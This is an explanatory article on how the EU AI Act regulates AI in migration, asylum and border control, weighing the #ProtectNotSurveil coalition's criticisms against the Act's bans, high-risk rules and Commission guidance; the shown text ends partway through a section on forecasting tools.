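# The EU AI Act and migration control: what the law does, what it leaves out, and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's verdict

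## What did #ProtectNotSurveil ask of the AI Act, and what did it conclude?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies to companies and public authorities, including the border guards, visa offices and asylum agencies that use AI on people trying to enter or stay in the EU. On 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament adopted the Act, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition of rights organisations and researchers published *A dangerous precedent* (2024). The coalition argued that the Act gives police, migration and security authorities a separate and weaker set of rules, at the expense of "people on the move", its term for migrants, asylum seekers, refugees and undocumented people. On its website, *EU #Protect Not Surveil*, it concedes that the term is imperfect because some of these people have lived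 in the EU for a long time.

### How the Act works and how it passed

The Act regulates uses of AI, with stricter duties for riskier uses. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. Examples in the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, include social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

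High-risk systems are lawful only if the organisations behind them assess and reduce the risks, keep logs, ensure accuracy and enable human oversight. An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers (Annex I), or because its use is listed in Annex III. Point 7 of Annex III covers migration, asylum and border control. Most other AI is subject to a few transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes, or none.

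These obligations fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is the body that uses it. If a company sells risk-scoring software to an immigration ministry, the company is the provider and the ministry is the deployer. Under the definitions in *Article 3*, reproduced in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, a public authority can also be a provider, so a ministry that builds and uses its own tool is both.

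The Commission proposed the law in April 2021. Parliament adopted its own version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (SCL, *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority*, 2023). According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, three-way talks (trilogues) with the Commission and the Council, where the national governments sit, were due to open that evening. The last trilogue ran for 37 hours (Agence Europe, 2024), and the negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, though most of its provisions were to apply later, in stages.

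The EU has since amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses, including migration, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also banned AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

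### The coalition and its four demands

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, began coordinating civil society work on the planned law in 2020. Sarah Chander, who worked on it at EDRi, said in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition* that the organisers soon saw a need for a separate group on migration. That group drew on Petra Molnar's research, *Technological Testing Grounds*, collected cases of harm in Europe and drafted joint amendments. Statewatch's briefing *A clear and present danger* was written to accompany them. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, said in the same interview that the group also faced EU policymakers, and some people in the digital rights field, who thought migration was not a digital rights issue.

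The name #ProtectNotSurveil came later. Access Now, EDRi, the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM) and the Refugee Law Lab at York University launched a website under that name on 9 February 2023. At the time, two parliamentary committees were debating which AI systems to ban. Access Now's *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move* announced the launch. By March 2024 the coalition listed three academics and 15 organisations, including Amnesty International, Privacy International and Statewatch.

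The demands themselves are slightly older than the name. The same four organisations drafted an open letter in December 2022, *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move*, which Access Now published with a long list of signatories. They asked first for bans on four kinds of system, on the ground that no technical fix or procedural safeguard could make them acceptable:

- Predictive analytics used to stop migration. Forecasts of where people will try to cross a border irregularly can help authorities, often in countries outside the EU, to halt them before they can ask for asylum. The drafters saw a risk of refoulement, the return of people to a place where they face persecution or serious harm.
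- Automated risk assessment and profiling, which estimates whether a migrant is likely to break the law or threaten security. The letter called this inherently discriminatory, because it prejudges people on factors outside their control.
- Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. AI "lie detectors", which claim to infer emotions from biometric data, were the main example, and the drafters considered them pseudo-science.
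- Remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance, at borders and in and around detention facilities.

The second demand was a longer high-risk list. The drafters wanted it to include biometric identification systems such as mobile fingerprint scanners, which they linked to racial profiling in identity checks; border surveillance equipment such as drones and thermal cameras; and the forecasting of migration flows. The first demand would ban forecasting where authorities use it to stop people, while the second would impose high-risk duties where they use it to plan. The drafters thought planning forecasts mattered because a wrong one can leave a country without enough reception places or asylum staff.

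Their third demand concerned a carve-out in Article 83 of the Commission's proposal (Article 111 in the final Act) for AI in the EU's large-scale IT systems for migration. These systems include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints; the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to share alerts; and ETIAS, the planned travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa. The drafters put the systems' planned capacity at over 300 million records. They argued that the carve-out would create a double standard in which the protection of a person's rights depended on their migration status.

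Finally, the coalition asked for three measures on transparency and oversight. Users of high-risk systems should carry out and publish a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using a system, and repeat it while the system is in use. Authorities should register in the EU database every high-risk use of AI in migration, and every other public use there, with no exception for migration or law enforcement. People harmed by a system, or public interest organisations acting on their behalf, should be able to demand an explanation, complain and obtain a remedy.

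Sources differ on how many signed. On the day of release, Access Now gave 163 organisations and 29 individuals, or 192 in all, and Statewatch's *The EU Artifical Intelligence Act must protect people on the move* has a numbered list with the same totals. AlgorithmWatch's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* also reaches 192, counting AlgorithmWatch itself and "191 organizations and individuals". Privacy International's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* wrongly describes all 192 as organisations. EDRi's *Civil society calls for the EU AI act to better protect people* (2022) gives 195, which matches a longer list on Access Now's site of 165 organisations and 30 individuals. That list includes two organisations twice, the Mexican group R3D and the Center for Muslim Rights in Denmark, and names one person among the organisations. Corrected, it has 162 organisations and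 31 individuals.

### What Parliament accepted in June 2023

Parliament's negotiating position met many of these demands. Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023), published on the day of the vote, lists the changes. Parliament extended the high-risk list to all biometric identification systems and, in migration, to predictive analytics and border surveillance, which is nearly everything the letter had asked for under that heading. It brought the EU migration databases within the scope of the Act, but only after a grace period that Access Now thought far too long. It also required deployers of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights, required public authorities to publish the results, and allowed the public database to include entries on how authorities use such systems.

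The outcome on bans was mixed. Parliament voted to prohibit emotion recognition in border management, law enforcement, workplaces and education. It also voted to prohibit discriminatory biometric categorisation, real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, and most identification from recorded footage. It refused to ban either automated risk assessment in migration procedures or predictive analytics used to curtail migration.

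Rodelli responded that Parliament had "drawn a thick line between the haves and the have nots", and Access Now wrote in its headline that the bans did not extend to migrants at the borders. The headline was too sweeping, since Access Now's own list of gains included the ban on emotion recognition in border management. The criticism does fit risk assessment and predictive analytics, the two practices that Parliament refused to ban.

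Access Now also gave two warnings for the trilogues. The first was about a new layer in Article 6 that would let companies decide for themselves that a system in a listed area was not high-risk; the final Act has a version of this filter in Article 6(3). The second was against any attempt to exempt national security, law enforcement or migration authorities from the Act. Alyna Smith of PICUM later told the European AI & Society Fund that she was proud of Parliament's position and that the final text was "a disappointment in many ways". Between the two, the ban on emotion recognition at borders was lost; the final ban covers workplaces and education.

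### The verdict of March 2024

The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition acknowledged that the Act takes positive steps in other areas, but it made six complaints about migration, listed below in the coalition's own terms.

1. **The bans do not reach migration.** Lawmakers refused to ban discriminatory risk assessment in migration, or predictive analytics that facilitate pushbacks, in which authorities force people back across a border without examining their claims. The ban on emotion recognition does not apply to migration either, despite documented cases of AI lie detectors at borders.
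2. **The high-risk list has gaps.** It leaves out biometric identification systems, fingerprint scanners and the forecasting tools that authorities use to predict, interdict and curtail migration. Such systems will escape the Act's obligations.
3. **EU databases have until 2030.** AI in Eurodac, the Schengen Information System, ETIAS and similar systems does not have to comply before then.
4. **The Act does not cover exports.** A European company may sell a system abroad that the Act bans at home. The coalition pointed to evidence of human rights violations that EU-made surveillance technology had facilitated, with China and the Occupied Palestinian Territories as examples.
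5. **Registration is secret.** Public authorities must enter their high-risk systems in a public database, but law enforcement and migration authorities have an exemption. Affected people, journalists and civil society will therefore be unable to find out where these authorities use AI.
6. **National security is exempt.** Member states can free themselves from the rules for any activity that they consider relevant to national security. The coalition called this "in essence a blanket exemption", which could in theory extend to any matter of migration, policing or security.

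The last two complaints are the most serious. The coalition argued that the problems they describe together amount to a "parallel legal framework" for police, migration and security authorities, and "codify impunity" for the use of surveillance technology. It blamed pressure from member states, law enforcement and the security industry. Rodelli went further than the written statement in her interview with the European AI & Society Fund, saying that the Act lets these authorities use even "supposedly prohibited" systems indiscriminately against racialised people.

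Most of the list was already in the 2022 open letter. Exports and national security are additions, although Access Now had raised national security before the trilogues. The six items do not include the filter mechanism, which Access Now had called a serious loophole in June 2023, or the impact assessments and remedies demanded in the letter.

Some members saw the Act as only one part of a larger problem. Statewatch director Chris Jones said in EDRi's *The EU AI Act fails migrants and people on the move* (2024) that EU governments and agencies, including the border agency Frontex, had violated the rights of migrants and refugees for decades, and that the Act would work alongside new restrictive asylum laws.

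The coalition's later work follows that wider view. It campaigned against a reform giving more powers to Europol, the EU's police agency, and in *The EU wants to expand deportations, including of children*, it called on the EU to withdraw its proposed Deportation Regulation. It also returned to the AI Act, issuing a joint statement with the AI Act civil society coalition after a Commission consultation on the bans closed in December 2024. Statewatch highlighted the statement's call for a broad reading of the bans. In November 2026 the coalition launched *Digital Borders Exposed*, an interactive online tool presented by Rodelli (2026). It maps the surveillance technology behind EU migration policy by place, type of technology, political purpose and legal basis.

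## Which uses of AI on migrants does the Act ban?

Border guards, visa offices and asylum agencies must obey the general bans in Article 5, though none is specific to migration control. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Breaking them can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

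### Emotion recognition and AI lie detectors

Article 5(1)(f) bans placing on the market, putting into service or using AI to infer people's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), which are not binding, interpret "emotions" to include intentions. The ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, so it does not apply to software that judges mood from written text.

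The Commission also reads "workplace" broadly, to include job applicants and volunteers, but the ban doesn't protect the people staff deal with. A call centre may use voice analysis to track anger in its customers but not in its employees. By the same reasoning, a border force may use emotion recognition on the travellers it questions but not on its own officers.

The reasons for the ban are in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. *Recital 44*, in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, first cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does so inconsistently, so the systems are unreliable and potentially discriminatory. The recital then adds the imbalance of power at work and in education. Only this second reason could explain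 why the ban covers only those two settings, and it applies at least as strongly to a person whose entry or asylum claim depends on the officer asking the questions. The Commission's own guidance on point 7 of Annex III, *Migration, asylum and border control management*, describes people in these procedures as often particularly vulnerable and dependent on the authorities' decisions.

Parliament's 2023 text would have banned emotion recognition in border management and law enforcement as well. Caso's *In the name of security (against science)* (2025) calls the final version a reversal of the precautionary principle, because lawmakers acknowledged serious scientific doubts about the technology but banned it only in narrow cases. Niovi Vavoula, one of the three academics in the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, argued in Verfassungsblog's *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (2024) that the Act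 should have banned all emotion recognition. She argued that facial expressions do not reveal inner emotional states, and that using them to judge foreigners would automate racialised suspicion.

The best-known example is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that tested an automated lie detector. Evelien Brouwer's *EU's AI Act and Migration Control* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) explains that, before travelling, people had a registration interview with an "avatar" border guard on a screen. Software analysed their non-verbal behaviour, including tiny movements, and could produce a risk score indicating whether they were lying.

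The German politician Patrick Breyer sued the European Research Executive Agency for the project's documents. The EU's Court of Justice accepted that the agency could limit what it disclosed about the results to protect the commercial interests of the organisations involved. Brouwer considers this secrecy a problem, particularly because experts have warned that such lie detectors rest on pseudo-science. The secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check how well the system worked.

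The Act does not ban tools of this kind. Point 7(a) of Annex III lists "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk, although the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, had called for a complete ban. The European Commission gives two examples:

- At an airport, border guards take a traveller aside for a closer check. During the interview, an AI system analyses the traveller's verbal and non-verbal responses and gives the officer a "supplementary credibility indicator".
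- During a visa interview, an AI system analyses the applicant's voice patterns and answers, and gives the consular officer indications of whether the statements are true.

Authorities may use both if they and their suppliers meet the high-risk duties. Those duties do not apply until December 2027, so for now the Act neither bans such tools nor applies its main safeguards to them.

### Scoring people and predicting crime

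Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring, which the Act defines more broadly than a government ranking of all citizens. The ban covers AI that evaluates people over time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from.

The European Commission applies this test to two examples from refugee camps and reaches different conclusions. In the first, a migration authority uses cameras and motion sensors to assess whether particular residents are likely to abscond. The Commission writes that the ban may apply if all its conditions are met. In the second, authorities use data about how people behaved in a camp to decide on resettlement or employment. The Commission considers this data relevant, so it places the practice outside the ban as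 long as the authorities follow EU migration law and treat people proportionately. It does not explain why obeying camp rules is relevant to whether someone should get a job.

The Commission's guidance on Annex III describes two systems closer to everyday border control. The first ranks visa applicants by their predicted risk of overstaying, using nationality and similar proxies, so that certain groups face more intensive checks. The Commission considers it high-risk, and banned only if it amounts to generalised scoring of social behaviour over time and across contexts. The second infers from a traveller's recent online searches how likely they are to migrate irregularly, and flags them to border guards. It too is lawful unless it amounts to social scoring or a banned form of crime prediction.

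The Commission seems to be stricter about welfare. Its guidelines treat a system as banned if it estimates the risk of benefit fraud from factors such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse or behaviour on social platforms, even if the agency does not build a general score of trustworthiness. A traveller's search history also comes from a context largely unrelated to border control, so a court could decide the online search example differently. Authorities have a better defence for visa ranking, because the ban does not affect lawful evaluation for a specific purpose, and EU visa law requires consulates to assess whether applicants intend to leave before their visa expires.

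Article 5(1)(d) bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a criminal offence, if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Recital 42 mentions nationality and place of birth among these characteristics. States can refuse entry or a visa to someone they consider a threat to public policy or internal security, but Brouwer argues that the ban prevents them from basing that refusal on an AI risk assessment unless the person is already under suspicion.

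That goes slightly further than the European Commission's reading. Existing suspicion most clearly takes a system outside the ban, but the Commission accepts that other information may also do so if it is "real, substantial and meaningful". AI may also support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

The ban also excludes administrative offences, and this second limit matters more for migration. Countries differ on whether irregular entry or overstaying is a crime, but EU courts consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as how national law classifies it. Harsher penalties for irregular migration therefore strengthen the argument that a country's authorities may not predict it from a person's profile alone.

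### Faces, voices and live identification

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI that builds or expands facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV. Brouwer points out that authorities therefore may not enlarge the EU's migration databases this way. The later deadline for AI in those databases does not postpone the ban, because Article 111 sets that deadline without prejudice to Article 5. The Act still allows targeted searches. The European Commission regards searching the internet for matches to one person's photograph as targeted, which would let an asylum office look up an individual applicant. The ban does not cover voice samples, or databases that were compiled before it took effect and have not been expanded by scraping since. Data protection law still applies to both.

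Article 5(1)(g) bans biometric categorisation, where it means using a person's biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban could matter in asylum cases, where claims often depend on these characteristics. For instance, an authority may not use facial analysis to test whether an applicant is gay. The list does not include country of origin, however. Authorities may use AI to analyse recorded speech and suggest where an asylum seeker comes from, because the European Commission classes this use as high-risk rather than prohibited.

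The last of these bans, Article 5(1)(h), covers the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Live facial recognition on a street is the typical case. There are three exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack;
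- finding suspects of certain serious crimes.

A judge or an independent administrative authority must normally approve each use in advance.

Border checks fall largely outside the ban on live facial recognition because publicly accessible spaces "should not include prisons or border control", according to recital 19 in the copy of the Act published by Digital Policy Alert. Under the same recital, a site such as an airport can be partly public. Police who scan faces in an open departures hall may therefore need to satisfy one of the exceptions, while border guards who do so at passport control do not. The ban also applies to law enforcement and not to immigration checks as such, so the European Commission lists live facial recognition for identity checks at border crossings as high-risk.

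Vavoula warns that authorities could misuse the exceptions to justify mass surveillance of people arriving by sea, who may be trafficking victims, in danger on unseaworthy boats, or offenders under immigration law. The last is less of a risk than she suggests, because the exception for suspects covers only crimes listed in Annex II with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and irregular entry is not one of them.

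### The two bans that lawmakers refused

The coalition also wanted Article 5 to cover discriminatory risk assessment in migration and forecasting that facilitates pushbacks. Neither ban is in the Act.

The disagreement over risk assessment is about whether a fair system is possible. Vavoula accepts that AI could make decisions more neutral and consistent, but warns that biased design could make them less so. If fair systems are possible, the Act's duties for high-risk systems and existing discrimination law might be enough. Four organisations that later joined the coalition rejected that premise in the open letter of December 2022, calling this kind of profiling inherently discriminatory.

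Other EU law already bans some uses of AI on migrants. Brouwer notes that in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about governments' use of airline passenger data, the Court of Justice prohibited self-learning systems for determining risk profiles. The judgment shows that an outright ban is workable in at least one area of border security, though it does not directly cover visa or asylum decisions.

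Forecasting is harder to judge because a government can use the same prediction to prepare reception places or to stop people from arriving. The first use is a good reason not to ban forecasting altogether, and the letter called for a ban only on the second. Such a ban would fit Article 5, where the rule on live facial recognition also depends on the user's purpose.

Lawmakers addressed the danger in recital 60, which Brouwer quotes. Under it, authorities should "in no circumstances" use AI to get around their obligations under the UN Refugee Convention, and should not use it in ways that breach the principle of non-refoulement. However, a recital cannot create a prohibition by itself. Other rules already make pushbacks unlawful, but they mainly target the state that carries out the pushback. A ban in Article 5 could also have applied to the company that supplied the forecasts.

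### Exporting banned systems

The coalition's complaint about exports is correct for most of the bans. Article 5 prohibits placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The Act defines "placing on the market" as making a system available on the Union market for the first time, and "putting into service" as supplying it for first use in the Union. Article 2 also covers providers that supply systems in the EU. The Act therefore bars a European company from selling a social scoring system to a ministry in an EU country, but not to a ministry elsewhere.

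Under Article 2, the Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU when the output of their system is used inside it. It exempts foreign authorities that cooperate with the EU on law enforcement or judicial matters, if they offer adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. Article 2 also covers deployers established in the EU, so a European border agency probably could not avoid the bans by running a prohibited system abroad.

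The European Commission notes that Article 5(1)(h) bans only the use of live facial recognition systems, so companies may sell them inside the EU as well as outside it.

### Is the coalition's first complaint accurate?

The AI Omnibus gave lawmakers a chance to revisit these decisions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans, on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material, but neither concerns migration. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Access Now, Amnesty International and others, calls the harms behind the new bans real and severe. It criticises lawmakers for "a selective recognition of harms" because they left emotion recognition in migration and the export of banned systems untouched.

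The Act's general bans apply to migration authorities, and the European Commission confirms that the Act covers the activities of Frontex. An asylum office that inferred applicants' religion from their faces would be breaking the law, as would a border agency that filled a facial recognition database with images scraped from social media. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's statement that prohibitions "do not extend to the migration context" is therefore too broad as written. The coalition is right, however, about the specific practices it had asked lawmakers to ban. AI lie detectors, risk scoring of visa applicants and forecasts that help authorities turn people back are all generally lawful under Article 5.

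## Which migration systems are high-risk, and what does that require?

Most of the border and asylum tools that escape the bans in Article 5 still fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Point 7 of *Annex III* covers four uses of AI by national authorities, EU bodies or anyone acting on their behalf:

- (a) polygraphs and similar tools;
- (b) assessing a risk posed by a person who intends to enter a member state or has already entered, including a security risk, a health risk or a risk of irregular migration;
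- (c) helping authorities to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and related complaints, which includes assessing how reliable the evidence is;
- (d) detecting, recognising or identifying people in migration, asylum or border control, except for verifying travel documents.

Most of the detail on how to read these four lines comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. The Commission opened the draft to public comment until 23 July 2026, ahead of formal adoption, according to its summary web page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission's online guide to the Act uses the same migration examples, so those could change too. Even the final version will not be binding, and the Court of Justice will have the final say on how to interpret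 the Act, but Jones Day predicts in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) that the authorities enforcing the Act will use the guidelines as a benchmark.

Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system. A risk-scoring tool stays on the high-risk list even if a border force leaves the final decision to an officer or hires a contractor to run it. But the European Commission does not regard a private company as acting on an authority's behalf if it is only meeting its own legal obligations. Airlines face penalties for carrying people without valid papers, so an airline that uses AI to decide whom to refuse boarding would probably fall outside point 7.

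### Listing a use does not authorise it

Point 7 applies to the four uses only "in so far as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law", so an authority cannot treat the list as a legal basis. If an asylum office wants to analyse applicants' phones, another law must give it the power to search them, and it must respect data protection law and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Under Recital 60, it should also follow the procedural rules in the EU's visa and asylum laws. AI that draws on a shared EU database must comply with that database's limits on purpose and access.

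However, the phrase adds no restriction of its own. If no specific law forbids AI lie detectors at a border, a traveller who objects to one has to argue that it breaches the Charter or data protection law.

### The filter mechanism

Some systems in the listed areas do only clerical work. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt such a system from high-risk status if it meets at least one of four conditions. The system must be intended to:

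- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing documents.

The exemption does not apply to a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or movements. Sorting people by age is not necessarily profiling, but using their age to predict whether they will overstay is. This leaves little room for exemptions under point 7(b), because a tool that gives a named traveller a risk score almost certainly profiles them.

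The Commission's examples show where it draws the line. The systems in the left-hand column are either exempt or outside point 7 altogether.

| Not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|
| Transcribing, translating or neutrally summarising an asylum interview | Scoring the applicant's credibility |
| Marking word-for-word differences between two statements | Labelling a difference as a credibility concern |
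| Extracting all the location data from a phone, without preferring any of it | Using phone data to check an applicant's account of their route |
| A drone that detects people in distress, used only for rescue | A drone that detects people and alerts a border patrol |
| Flagging a vehicle for technical inspection after an unusually long journey | Flagging a named traveller for the same reason |
| Flagging a whole flight for health tests | Selecting individual passengers for health tests |

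The rescue drone does not need the filter, because rescue is not border control. If its provider intends it for both rescue and border control, it is high-risk. This matters at sea, where the same patrol may both rescue people and stop them from entering.

Interview transcription is harder to classify. The Commission places it outside point 7(a), because it does not detect lies, but inside point 7(c) when it helps officials to examine a claim. There it counts as an exempt preparatory task, so the provider must document why it considers the system exempt and register it. Under recital 53, the output of a preparatory task should have very little influence on the assessment that follows. A translated asylum interview may be the main evidence in the case, so it is difficult to argue that it meets this description. The Commission withdraws the exemption from a system that introduces elements the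 applicant never mentioned. Read literally, this would cover a language model that invents details, but the exemption depends on what the provider intends the system to do, and no provider intends its system to invent details.

The phone and vehicle examples are also open to challenge. The Commission lists location and movements among the personal aspects that profiling can evaluate, yet accepts that reconstructing someone's route from their phone can be merely preparatory. In the vehicle example, the system is not high-risk even if guards routinely check the passengers after it flags a vehicle. Those passengers may be treated much as if the system had flagged them by name.

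Providers decide for themselves whether the filter applies. Vavoula predicted in 2024 that most AI systems in migration would escape high-risk status this way. She also noted that Parliament had wanted providers to send the competent authority a reasoned notification, which the final Act does not require. The Commission's draft makes her prediction less likely, since it interprets the filter narrowly and rules it out for risk scores and, in general, for tools that assess evidence. If authorities notice that a system has been misclassified, they can reclassify it, and can fine the provider if it did so to avoid the rules.

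### How two low-risk tools can make a high-risk system

A provider could try to avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts, none of which assesses a person. The Commission deals with this in an example about overstaying.

Suppose an AI system analyses past travel records and finds that 2% of visitors on most routes overstay, but 12% of those who arrive on one route in summer do. A government might use these statistics to decide where to post staff. Point 7(b) does not cover this system, because the statistics describe routes and nobody can identify an individual from them.

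A ministry then connects the statistics to a rule engine, ordinary software that follows fixed instructions, to flag every traveller whose route has an overstay rate above 10%. The rule engine is not AI, so the Act does not cover it on its own. But together, the two single out named people for closer checks. The Commission treats the combination as one high-risk system and does not allow the filter. In this illustration, 88 of every 100 people on the flagged route would have left on time, and the system would send all of them to a second check because of what other travellers did.

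The EU's planned travel authorisation, ETIAS, has a similar design. Brouwer says it will compare applicants' data with risk indicators for security, irregular migration and public health, and national officials will process any match by hand. She wrote in 2024 that the screening did not yet use AI, though eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large databases, had suggested using it to detect suspicious applications. By the Commission's reasoning, if AI produced the risk indicators, the whole screening could be high-risk even if simple software did the matching. The later deadline for large-scale IT systems would still apply.

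### What providers and authorities must do

From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk migration system must:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life;
- use training and test data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible;
- make the system record events automatically in logs, and supply technical documentation and instructions;
- design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and make it accurate, robust and secure.

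The deploying authority must follow the system's instructions for use, monitor how it works and assign trained staff to oversee it. It must normally keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system makes or helps make decisions about people, Article 26 requires the authority to tell them that it is using high-risk AI.

Public authorities must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the system, and update it when circumstances change. Under Article 27, the assessment must cover how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, and what they will do if that harm occurs. In November 2026 the Commission invited comments on a draft questionnaire for these assessments. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*,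 authorities will have to use the final version and notify the results to their market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The open letter of December 2022 had also asked for the results to be published.

Article 86 lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Brouwer argues that the undefined wording leaves authorities much leeway, but that courts should read it together with the right to an effective remedy. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice held that people must be able to understand how the assessment criteria and programs work, so they can decide whether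 to challenge them.

A visa applicant refused by a consulate can use this right. It helps people far less when a patrol intercepts their boat after an AI alert, because they may never receive a formal decision to question.

Under Article 85, anyone who believes that an authority or company has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. Public interest organisations can complain too, which partly meets the coalition's demand that they be able to act. But the market surveillance authority only has to take complaints into account in its work, so a complaint does not guarantee the person a remedy. To get one, they must usually go to court under data protection, asylum or administrative law.

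### Who checks compliance

A high-risk system must be assessed against the requirements before it goes into use, and for most migration systems the provider does this itself. Article 43 prescribes this "internal control" for point 7 systems, without the outside assessor (a "notified body") that EU law requires for some products. Vavoula objects that this gives providers too much discretion and weakens accountability.

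Biometric systems are an exception. A migration system may also fall under point 1 of Annex III, which covers remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. The European Commission writes that such a system needs a third-party assessment, but the Act lets a provider that fully applies harmonised standards (the official technical specifications for meeting the Act's requirements) choose internal control instead. Few providers could do so yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

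An AI lie detector that infers emotions or intentions from a traveller's face would probably need an outside assessment, while a system that ranks visa applicants by nationality would not, even though it could affect far more people. If a system that immigration or asylum authorities will use needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority carries it out.

Article 74 requires each country to appoint its data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, to supervise migration systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees EU agencies such as Frontex. For most migration tools, this independent supervision begins only after the provider has approved its own system.

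### Does the list leave out biometric identification and fingerprint scanners?

The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition complained in March 2024 that the high-risk list omits biometric identification systems, fingerprint scanners and forecasting tools. On biometric identification, the complaint is largely wrong for migration. Two entries cover it:

- Point 1(a) lists remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database. It applies to any user, public or private.
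- Point 7(d) applies only to migration, asylum and border control, but it isn't limited to remote systems. It also covers detecting people without identifying them.

Besides live facial recognition at border crossings, the Commission's examples under point 7(d) include surveillance towers and satellite services that alert patrols to people approaching a border, sensors that find people hidden in vehicles, and systems that track individuals in detention centres. To this extent, the high-risk list covers border surveillance, as the 2022 open letter had requested.

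Biometric verification is the main gap. The Commission does not consider an automated gate high-risk if it only compares a traveller's face with their passport photo to confirm their identity. If the gate also searches a criminal database, the Commission treats it as remote identification. The official reason for excluding verification, in recital 17, is that it is likely to have only a minor effect on people's rights. Vavoula responds that verification can also discriminate.

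A fingerprint scanner may or may not be high-risk, depending on how it is used. The Commission gives the example of an officer comparing a person's finger with the print stored on their own identity card, which is not high-risk. If an immigration officer instead searches a database to find out who someone is, point 7(d) should apply to any AI involved, because it covers "identifying" people and the Commission does not consider the type of sensor decisive.

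The coalition had in mind police stopping people in the street and scanning their fingers, which is a difficult case to classify. Point 1(a) probably does not apply, because the Commission limits it to identification without the person's active involvement and interprets involvement broadly. It even regards a suspect photographed in custody as actively involved. The check would then be high-risk only if it served migration control. Police could describe it as an ordinary identity check, although the Commission's approach to dual-use drones suggests that one intended migration purpose should be enough. The coalition's complaint is therefore partly right about fingerprint scanners, particularly when police use them outside formal border procedures.

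The draft guidelines also narrow some gaps that critics had identified. Brouwer wrote in 2024 that the list left out tools for extracting phone data and recognising dialects. The Commission now places both under point 7(c) when they help to assess a claim, but it excludes the neutral extraction of phone data. Point 7 still does not clearly cover AI that matches refugees with resettlement countries. Brouwer warns that such matching could be biased and stigmatising.

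### Should forecasting be on the list?

The coalition is right that the final Act does not list forecasting systems as high-risk. Parliament tried to include systems that predict trends in migration and border crossings. The Commission's draft confirms that point 7(b) does not cover AI that predicts migration flows or identifies possible irregular migration networks, as long as nobody can identify individuals from the results.

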